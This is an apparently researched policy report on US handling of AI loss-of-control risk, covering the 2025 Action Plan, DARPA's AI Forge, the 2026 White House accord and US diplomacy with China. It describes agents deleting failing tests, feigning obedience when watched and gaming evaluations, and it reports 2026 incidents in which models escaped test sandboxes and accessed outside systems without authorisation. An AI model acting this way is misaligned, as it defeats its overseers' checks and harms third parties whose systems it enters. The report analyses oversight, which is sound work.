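The Trump administration's Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. According to Breaking Defense, the plan said this makes it "challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and in other settings where lives are at stake. The administration thus treated poorly understood models mainly as an obstacle to using AI.

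It recommended a research programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on three subjects:

- interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does
- control
- robustness against deliberate attack.

It also proposed hackathons where outside experts would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called the research plans "great to see", but wanted them to cover neglected problems such as how AI agents interact with each other. Insurance Journal (2025) complained that the White House had ignored how general AI and superintelligence would make models even harder to understand.

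The plan did not require anyone to measure whether a company could control its model. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also left autonomy off his list of risks for CAISI to focus on. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with AI companies to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST said CAISI would conduct pre-deployment evaluations and research on AI security, but did not specify tests for loss of control.

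The research programme produced the frankest federal document on the subject. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want funding, warns of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". DARPA traces such failures to two causes:

- Goal misspecification, which the Obama-era research plan had warned of in 2016. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to delete the ones it fails.
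- Goal misgeneralization. What the model learned works in training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. An agent that always worked under supervision may have learned to avoid getting caught, which looks exactly like obedience until nobody is watching.

DARPA wants researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy and to build containment that works even if it is. One of its examples is an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". Because checking every action would make agents too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing a sample of the rest. It also wants ways to steer or pause an agent while it is working.

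Much of this was already in the 2016 plan, but DARPA is writing about systems that the military is already buying.

### Who should be in control?

Trump's June 2026 order on model review does not mention loss of control, and its threshold depends only on cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service described a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from outside attack. That description is broadly right, although Biden's order did not require anyone to align a model.

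Three days later, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. It requires all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines these words. Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. These two abilities are close to what people would lose if they lost control of an AI system.

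The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. It gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard testing methods, parts of which may be classified.

But Trump was at least as concerned about control by vendors. He told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense for a military that fears a supplier could switch off its software in wartime, but it could also make loss of control harder to deal with. A developer that discovered a deployed model was deceiving its users might need federal approval before fixing it.

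The table compares the documents, leaving out Gladstone's because it was not government policy.

| Document | How it words the risk | Must an agency measure it? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Evading "human control or oversight" by deception | No, but companies had to report any self-replication tests | Companies report what they did about it |
| 2024 memorandum | "System autonomy" | Yes, if companies cooperate | AISI gives the developer feedback |
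| January 2025 draft guidance | Only in a footnote quoting the order | No | Nothing |
| CAISI's June 2025 mandate | Not named | No | Nothing |
| 2025 Action Plan | Models are hard to understand and predict | No, but agencies should fund research | Nothing |
| June 2026 order | Not named | No | Nothing |
| June 2026 memorandum | AI must be "steerable, and controllable" | Yes, for systems that national security agencies use | The agency should not adopt the system |
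| DARPA's June 2026 guide | "Misalignment", "rogue behavior", "deception and goal drift" | No, but it seeks better tests | Nothing |

### Why is the footing weaker than for biology or cyber?

Loss of control may involve no human adversary for security agencies to stop. In the June 2026 order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access. If an AI agent breaks into a server while doing a harmless job for its user, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

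The evidence for loss of control is also more disputed. Alondra Nelson had called the danger of AI turning against humans an industry talking point, and Ben Buchanan, who took AI risk very seriously, worried mainly about evil people using AI. Sceptics can fairly say that much of the evidence comes from contrived tests, in which evaluators give a model a goal and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. An agency with few evaluators might sensibly prefer to test whether models can help with cyberattacks, because it can check whether an attack works.

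MIRI responded that "we should not assume that uncertainty makes things safer". It argued that releasing a powerful model widely may be wrong when its developers can't tell what it can do.

By 2026 this concern had spread beyond campaigners. DARPA's list of research problems came out of a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that the participants reached a consensus on the problems, but it is much easier to agree that misalignment needs research than on how likely it is to cause a disaster.

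Measurement may be the hardest problem. To be 95% confident that an agent disobeys less than once in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 3,000 consecutive tasks without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is roughly 0.05. That is practical for short tasks. But the calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and DARPA warns that capable agents can "game" an evaluation once they learn that they are in one. A model that recognised every test could pass all 3,000 tasks and still disobey in use.

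Models can also withhold biology knowledge during tests, but evaluators can partly correct for this by retraining the model to answer as well as it can and comparing its answers with an expert's. They have no similar answer key for how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring.

MIRI raised a related problem in 2024. It wanted developers to adopt numerical limits, such as no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that releasing a model would kill more than 1,000 people, but admitted that there was no good way to tell whether a model had crossed one. For the most severe risks, it therefore wanted developers to make a positive case that the model was safe and have it independently assessed.

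This would reverse the burden of proof, which is politically difficult. DNA screening and faster patching reduce biological and cyber risks while leaving AI developers free to build what they like. If a company cannot control its model, however, the obvious remedy is to stop using it or not to train the next one. MIRI asked for firm commitments to halt development at certain capability levels, and Gladstone wanted legal limits on training. A government that believes it is in a race with China will be reluctant to look hard for a problem if solving it means restricting AI development.

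An American pause would do little good if a less careful developer elsewhere carried on, so officials who favour speed have a real argument against pausing. That argument does not justify leaving loss of control out of tests. Research on control avoids the conflict between speed and safety because it could make AI both safer and more useful to the military, which is probably why it remained in the Action Plan.

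### How much has the government spent?

Published federal funding for AI safety research is small. Biden's 2024 memorandum told eight departments and agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, but provided no money for it. In October 2023, the National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, part of it from Open Philanthropy. That programme covered machine-learning safety generally rather than loss of control in particular.

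AI Forge is more directly relevant. The DARPA official who runs the programme told universities in a letter to expect projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). But the programme's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, caps first-round projects at $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. Neither source gives a total budget. Ten projects at that cap would cost $15 million, about a thirtieth of the rough cost of one training run at Biden's reporting threshold. The projects would be divided among control, interpretability and robustness.

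Some of the rules may keep out good researchers. Each university can submit only one proposal per round, so a university with several strong groups has to choose between them. National laboratories cannot take part, and project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. But the results should be open source, so any developer could use them.

DARPA argues that private industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. By August 2026, 129 institutions had joined the programme, but the website listed no active projects.

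## How did the White House respond to the AI safety incidents of 2026?

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments in 2026, and some went on to access other organisations' systems. Trump responded that the companies should police themselves. On 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits, with no penalty for breaking it. In December the companies accepted deadlines under the accord.

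### What went wrong in the tests

Developers usually test a model's hacking skills in a closed environment, so that it can attack practice targets without reaching real ones, but these environments sometimes failed to contain the models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

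All three companies had reported incidents by 6 August, and Anthropic reported another in September. Late that month, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

None of the disclosed incidents did anything like catastrophic harm, but they matter because they are small, real cases of something close to loss of control. Sceptics could previously say that the evidence for this danger came from contrived tests. These incidents also happened during tests, but they involved real outside systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

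These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model told to break into a practice network may treat any machine it can reach as part of the exercise, and an engineer may have left a connection open. In that case, the remedy is to seal the test environment better. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model would find more of the openings engineers leave.

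On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Calls for a pause

The White House discussed its pre-release review framework with AI companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) noted that the meeting followed several incidents in which models "seemingly went rogue". Trump's June order had already set a 1 August deadline for the framework, so the incidents probably did not cause the meeting.

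By late September, some people in both industry and government wanted much more than a review and called for a pause on the most advanced AI development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, and progressives envisioned a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

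The companies' commercial plans were in tension with their stated concerns about safety. Basu calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development. Yet in a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company launched products meant to make AI more independent on the same day.

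### What Trump said

On the morning of 29 September, Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he says will surpass the Industrial Revolution. He then had lunch with the AI companies' leaders and took questions from reporters.

Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) transcript begins with a reporter asking who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump replied, "It's not AI, it's SI", and announced that the official name was now "super intelligence". Another reporter asked what his intelligence officials had told him a bad actor could do with the technology. He answered that "a good actor can do tremendous in terms of medical", and talked about medical discoveries.

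The question about accountability deserved an answer because, under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors may have nobody to charge when a model breaks into a computer system on its own.

A reporter also asked whether the accord was binding. Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." He compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Mascellino reports that Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules.

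Trump's few offhand answers are limited evidence of his views on AI risk. The same day, he signed an accord that named cyber, biological and chemical risks and took them seriously, though in public he preferred to talk about AI's benefits.

His advisers took a similar position. Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, one of the signers, disagreed most clearly that day, telling reporters that the accord was only "a start".

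Sacks's enthusiasm is a little surprising, because in May he had warned Trump that a later president could easily make voluntary model reviews compulsory. The accord raises the same concern, since its signers acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. He probably views the two differently because the June order lets officials examine a model before release, while the accord leaves the checking to the companies and people they hire.

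### The accord's four layers

The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The agreement fits on one page, with the signatures on another. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
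2. An internal checking team. It confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It hears from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

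Suppose a model under test connects to a hospital's server. The internal controls should detect the connection and cut it off. The checking team should confirm that the alarm worked and that engineers have closed the gap. The outside auditor should test whether the alarm would catch a similar connection. If the engineers haven't closed the gap because a product launch is a week away, the board committee should find out and make them close it.

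The board committee addresses the reported failure at OpenAI more directly than the other layers do. If executives dismiss a warning, the people who raised it or the auditors can take it to someone with power over those executives. How well this works depends on the board. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so a committee there would be in a weak position to stop him.

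The layers also provide less protection than three independent checks would. If the internal controls, the checking team and the auditor each missed one serious problem in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 problem in 125 would get past all three. But if the team and the auditor rely on the company's own monitoring records, a model that leaves no trace in those records could get past everyone. An auditor therefore needs to run its own tests on the models.

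The arrangement closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. This is a sensible model because it gives several people a duty to look for trouble. However, American law requires listed companies to have outside audits and an independent audit committee. Their auditors follow agreed standards, a public body inspects those auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord had no agreed standards for audits when the companies signed it, and it has no inspector and no penalty.

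### Comparison with the 2023 commitments

Four of the accord's six signers had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had joined those in September 2023, so only xAI was new. Amazon and Microsoft signed the commitments in July 2023 but did not sign the accord. The table covers the eight commitments in order and then compares how each agreement works.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
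|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Internal and outside red-teaming for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| 2. Sharing information | A forum on safety standards; work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with companies and governments | Regular meetings between the companies on standards and best practices |
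| 3. Security of model weights | Limits on access, secure storage and checks for insider threats | No specific promise reported |
| 4. Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties or prizes | None reported |
| 5. Marking AI content | Watermarks or similar methods | None reported |
| 6. Public reporting | Capabilities, limits and safety evaluations of significant new models | None reported; auditors and control teams report to the board committee |
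| 7. Societal risks | Research on bias, privacy and safety | None reported |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change | None reported |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Future law | Companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect | Companies may eventually support turning the measures into law, but commit to them regardless |
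| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments but goes further on the risks it covers. In 2023 the companies promised to test for self-replication. They now promise to watch for misalignment generally, from training onwards, and to prevent the kind of break-in that had just happened. The accord also addresses loss of control, which Trump's June order on model review had not mentioned.

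The accord also improves on the 2023 commitments by having someone check the companies' tests. Three separate groups should notice if a company runs a poor test, which was no one's job under the commitments.

The main loss is public disclosure. The 2023 commitments called for companies to publish their evaluations, so Wang and colleagues could later score how well each company had kept its commitments. If only a company's directors read an auditor's findings, outsiders will have much less information with which to judge the company. The accord's reported terms also give the government no right to see the findings, so a regulator could not easily intervene after a bad one.

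Companies can still publish more than they promised. A company that trusts its controls has some reason to, because a good report from a respected auditor would reassure customers. Huang made the commercial case for safety at the White House, saying that "safety is how trust is earned". But the companies with the worst findings will have the least reason to publish them.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

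Trump's other AI document that day was the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which changed the government's word for AI. A week earlier, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained that Trump was already using the new term in speech.

The order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. According to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term takes its meaning from the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The term therefore covers spam filters and programs that score mortgage applications.

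The government's broad use of "superintelligence" is mostly harmless, but it leaves people who worry about catastrophic risk without a useful word. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence, by which they meant one possible future kind of AI. Under the government's usage six days later, the same proposal could be read as a ban on even ordinary software such as spam filters. Officials who want to write about machines smarter than people now need another term.

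Lawyers see a more ordinary problem, which is that federal documents will increasingly use one term while state laws, international standards and companies' own policies use another. NIST began updating its communications within days.

Trump also wanted Congress to adopt the term. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any changes it would require to the definition of AI, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* The proposal was due on 28 November. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

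A definition limited to the most capable systems could affect frontier policy by giving Congress an existing category for safety rules. Simply renaming AI would not change the law.

### What happened after the signing?

Within a week, Trump created a body to deal with the subject, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that its members would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Putting Clayton in charge fits the administration's habit of treating frontier AI as a security matter, and it moved leadership on the issue further from the Commerce Department and CAISI.

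The accord itself had no published timetable until December. On 3 December the task force met executives from the six companies to set deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). SpaceX, xAI's parent company, took xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the results:

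- By 31 December 2026, the companies will hire external safety auditors.
- In January 2027, they will meet further deadlines on control standards and board reviews.

In *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the White House, gives 31 January as the date for minimum standards.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to agree on what to measure, so an auditor hired in December will have no common standard to apply. This order may be practical, since good evaluators are scarce and could help write the standards. But the companies are also helping to set the test they will have to pass. If the minimum standard is only that a company monitors its models, every signer will probably pass. A standard would be much harder to meet if a model had to stay inside a test environment while outside experts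 tried hard to get it to break out.

These deadlines are still more than the Biden administration secured for the 2023 commitments. Trump's officials called the signers back after nine weeks and got dates from them. The dates make it easier to enforce the accord through public pressure, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. It is unclear whether the companies will have to name their auditors, or what the task force will do if a company misses a deadline.

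## What has the United States said about catastrophic risk abroad?

Biden's officials signed several legally non-binding international statements on catastrophic AI risk, some of which named loss of control. Trump's officials refused to sign some later texts and told the UN that they rejected international control of AI. But they kept testing models with Britain, and in September 2026 they agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

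### What Biden's officials signed

| Date | Text | Who else agreed | What it said about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | The other G7 members | Developers should check for help with weapons, cyberattack and "self-replicating" models |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 27 countries, including China, and the EU | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
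| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution | Adopted without a vote | Nothing specific; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 26 countries and the EU, but not China | Severe risks include models that help make chemical or biological weapons, or "evade human oversight" |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi's statement in Lima | China | Humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
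| 20 November 2024 | Mission statement of the network of AI safety institutes | Eight countries and the EU | Members will cooperate on research, testing and guidance |

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the British summit that Vice President Harris attended after her speech in London. Its signatories said harm could be deliberate or could come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was a surprisingly direct reference to misalignment in a document that China also signed. But each country could still choose its own rules, and none had to report what it had done.

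The G7 code contains 11 actions for companies, most of them similar to commitments the White House had already obtained from American developers that summer. In April 2025, after Trump had returned to office, about 20 organisations published reports on how they followed the code.

American diplomats wrote the UN resolution, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The diplomats got this support partly by leaving out military AI and focusing on development and human rights. The resolution is therefore good evidence that Biden's officials wanted to lead on AI at the UN, but not that they were pressing the General Assembly on catastrophic risk.

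The Seoul texts contained the strongest commitments. Ministers said they would work out thresholds for severe model risks in time for the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House commitments of 2023 had not gone that far. One of the sixteen was Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, whose open-weight models later worried American evaluators.

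AISI chaired the first meeting of the network of institutes, held in San Francisco two weeks after Trump won the 2024 election. The network's first joint test, of Meta's Llama 3.1, covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in different languages. These were safe choices for governments that had never tested anything together, but they have little to do with catastrophic risks such as bioweapons.

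### Biden's talks with China

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

The nuclear statement that November was the main result of Biden's diplomacy with China on AI. It was narrower than Biden's rules from the month before, because it covered only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could check whether the other was complying, but both published the same commitment.

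### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", though he accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate. He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would mainly protect that company from competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz shared this suspicion.

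The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China and India. The statement contained very little about catastrophic risk and left out the thresholds promised in Seoul, though people often cite the US refusal as the moment America rejected AI safety. Britain also refused to sign, partly because the text did not deal properly with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted more attention to catastrophic risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

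Vance's speech matters more than the missing US signature because American officials had spent 15 months helping to document the risks of frontier models, and he told the same group of governments that risk was the wrong subject.

At the G7 summit in Canada that June, Trump joined a statement on AI and prosperity, which was mostly about helping small businesses and governments adopt AI.

### Trump's bioweapons proposal

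In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The proposal addresses a weakness in the convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system until the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American companies' secrets. Inspection is also technically difficult because a laboratory needs much the same equipment to make a vaccine as to make a weapon.

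Trump did not explain how his system would work. An AI system could plausibly compare a laboratory's purchases, publications and shipping records with its stated work and flag mismatches. But suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five are making weapons. A system that flagged 90% of those five and only 2% of the rest would produce about 200 false alarms and four or five correct ones. Someone would still have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

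Building a system that "everyone can trust" may be the hardest part. China and the United States would each have little reason to accept an accusation from a model trained in the other country. A workable system would probably need shared data, agreed tests of the model and international staff.

### Rejecting international control

The day after Trump's speech, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This is in tension with the bioweapons proposal, since enforcing a treaty against every country is a form of international control. The administration was probably willing to use AI to enforce a weapons treaty but did not want anyone abroad to regulate the technology itself.

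The UN bodies that provoked this were fairly mild. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence on AI and an annual dialogue for governments, neither of which could regulate companies. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

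That month the United States also declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*. The report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence on the capabilities and possible harms of general-purpose AI. Independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write it. About 30 countries backed the 2026 edition. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, according to Bengio.

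The lack of US support for the Safety Report is a stronger sign of a change in attitude than the refusal in Paris, because the report makes no policy recommendations and supporting it would not have bound anyone to anything.

At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi two weeks later, Kratsios repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI". But the United States signed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and dealt mainly with access and economic benefits. Critics thought it too general to protect anyone. American officials seem to have been willing to sign international documents on AI as long as these imposed no obligations and focused on growth.

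### What Trump said in 2026

Trump gave his most hostile speech on the subject at the UN on 22 September 2026. He called international efforts to regulate AI a "globalist scheme", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also disparagingly compared AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

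Trump's reason was the race with China. He said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large American lead (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). Other leaders asked for stronger safeguards at the same meeting (Euronews, 2026, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*).

Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump was a little more cautious. He told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". According to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he said these elements needed very careful management.

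Accounts differ on what he ruled out there. Prokerala, relying on press pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he vowed to block "globalist regulation". Only the second version leaves room for strict American rules, but either is plausible because his aversion to rules at home is well documented.

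### The channel with Beijing

While Trump was making these statements, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was negotiating with China about AI risk. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, two days before the UN speech, and their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (eNCA, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described that week's talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue. They were the first of Trump's second term, but US and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

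Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's State Council published nearly the same text the next day but wrote "AI" throughout. The White House, however, had said that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

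The two governments may find such a channel useful. Suppose an American model escapes its test environment, as several did in 2026, and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and have to guess whether Washington ordered it. A quick call from the Americans, with technical details that the bank can check, could stop China from retaliating. The call would work best if the two sides had already practised it and knew whom to ring.

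Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make roughly this argument in *Before the first AI crisis*. They want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need one. They write that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, which is consistent with the White House announcement, since the two governments agreed to talk and to build a channel but did not sign a treaty.

Bessent gave the fullest account of what he wanted from the talks in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said at the September summit he was reluctant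 to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident. If the threshold is too high, the countries will learn about near misses from the news instead of through the channel, and if it is too low, officials will start to ignore the alerts.

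The second round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance it, but no separate round seems to have been announced by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What did Trump and Xi agree about weapons?

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

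The first promise would require a human to take part when a ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile, even when there are only seconds to decide. The second would let the ship fire by itself but bar an AI system from starting a war. The second is much easier to keep and is probably what the two men meant, if they agreed on anything definite.

China's official account doesn't confirm either version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries the state news agency Xinhua's report, reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain "under human control". It does not mention a military agreement. Bessent's account covers a broader subject than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of a shared commitment because both governments published the 2024 one. Earlier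 in 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

### Did work with allies continue?

Cooperation with Britain continued through the change in tone. Trump signed a technology agreement in Britain in September 2025 that promised closer work between CAISI and UK AISI, including staff exchanges. American officials suspended it in December over trade disputes, but the two institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Trump's officials also promised similar cooperation with the institutes in Japan and South Korea.

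The wider network did less well, or at least the United States played a smaller role in it. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name, as the Commerce Department had done with AISI, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, though the United States stayed a member. The institutes continued to work on how to test models.

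Cooperation also became more one-sided. CAISI's 2025 mandate included resisting foreign regulation of American companies, and by September 2026 the White House wanted to examine new American models before UK AISI did. Making British evaluators wait reduces safety, because the two institutes' tests have different strengths and the British can find dangers that Americans miss. The two countries still cooperate, however, and their evaluators write joint reports, which an official who took Trump's UN speech literally would not expect.

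### Would agreements tie only America's hands?

The main argument against international agreements is that the United States would keep them and China would not. American companies have whistleblowers, hostile journalists and shareholders who sue, so people would probably find out if a company broke a limit on training. A Chinese laboratory working for the army could more easily hide a training run, and no inspector could demand to see its data centre. The agreement would then slow the United States, which has the more cautious developers.

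Trump's officials also distrust the forums. In the July 2025 Action Plan, they complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. Days later, China proposed a new global AI organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Even exchanging testing methods carries some risk, because a developer can use a good test of hacking ability to see what to improve.

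The opposing argument is that some dangers cross borders. A virus made with the help of a Chinese model would reach Chicago, and anyone can download an open-weight model wherever its developer is based. If American and Chinese developers each had a 5% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined annual risk would be about 9.8%. Strict American rules that cut the American developers' chance to 1% would lower the combined risk only to about 6%, and no American law could reduce it much further.

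Those numbers are invented, and a supporter of AI dominance would dispute the assumption that the Chinese share stays fixed, since it might rise if American caution let China take the lead. Bessent made a version of this point after Shenzhen, telling CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Mythos episode showed that a lead helps with defence, but it does less against accidents because it does not make a careless rival more careful.

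The strength of the objection about cheating depends on the kind of agreement. It is strong against a cap on training, which would need verification that doesn't yet exist, but weak against an incident channel, since a country gains little by staying silent and the other loses nothing by having a phone line. It is also weak against the scientific panel and the Safety Report, which restrict nobody. The administration has rejected both anyway, while accepting a channel with its main rival, so it seems to object to multilateral bodies more than to cooperation on risk.

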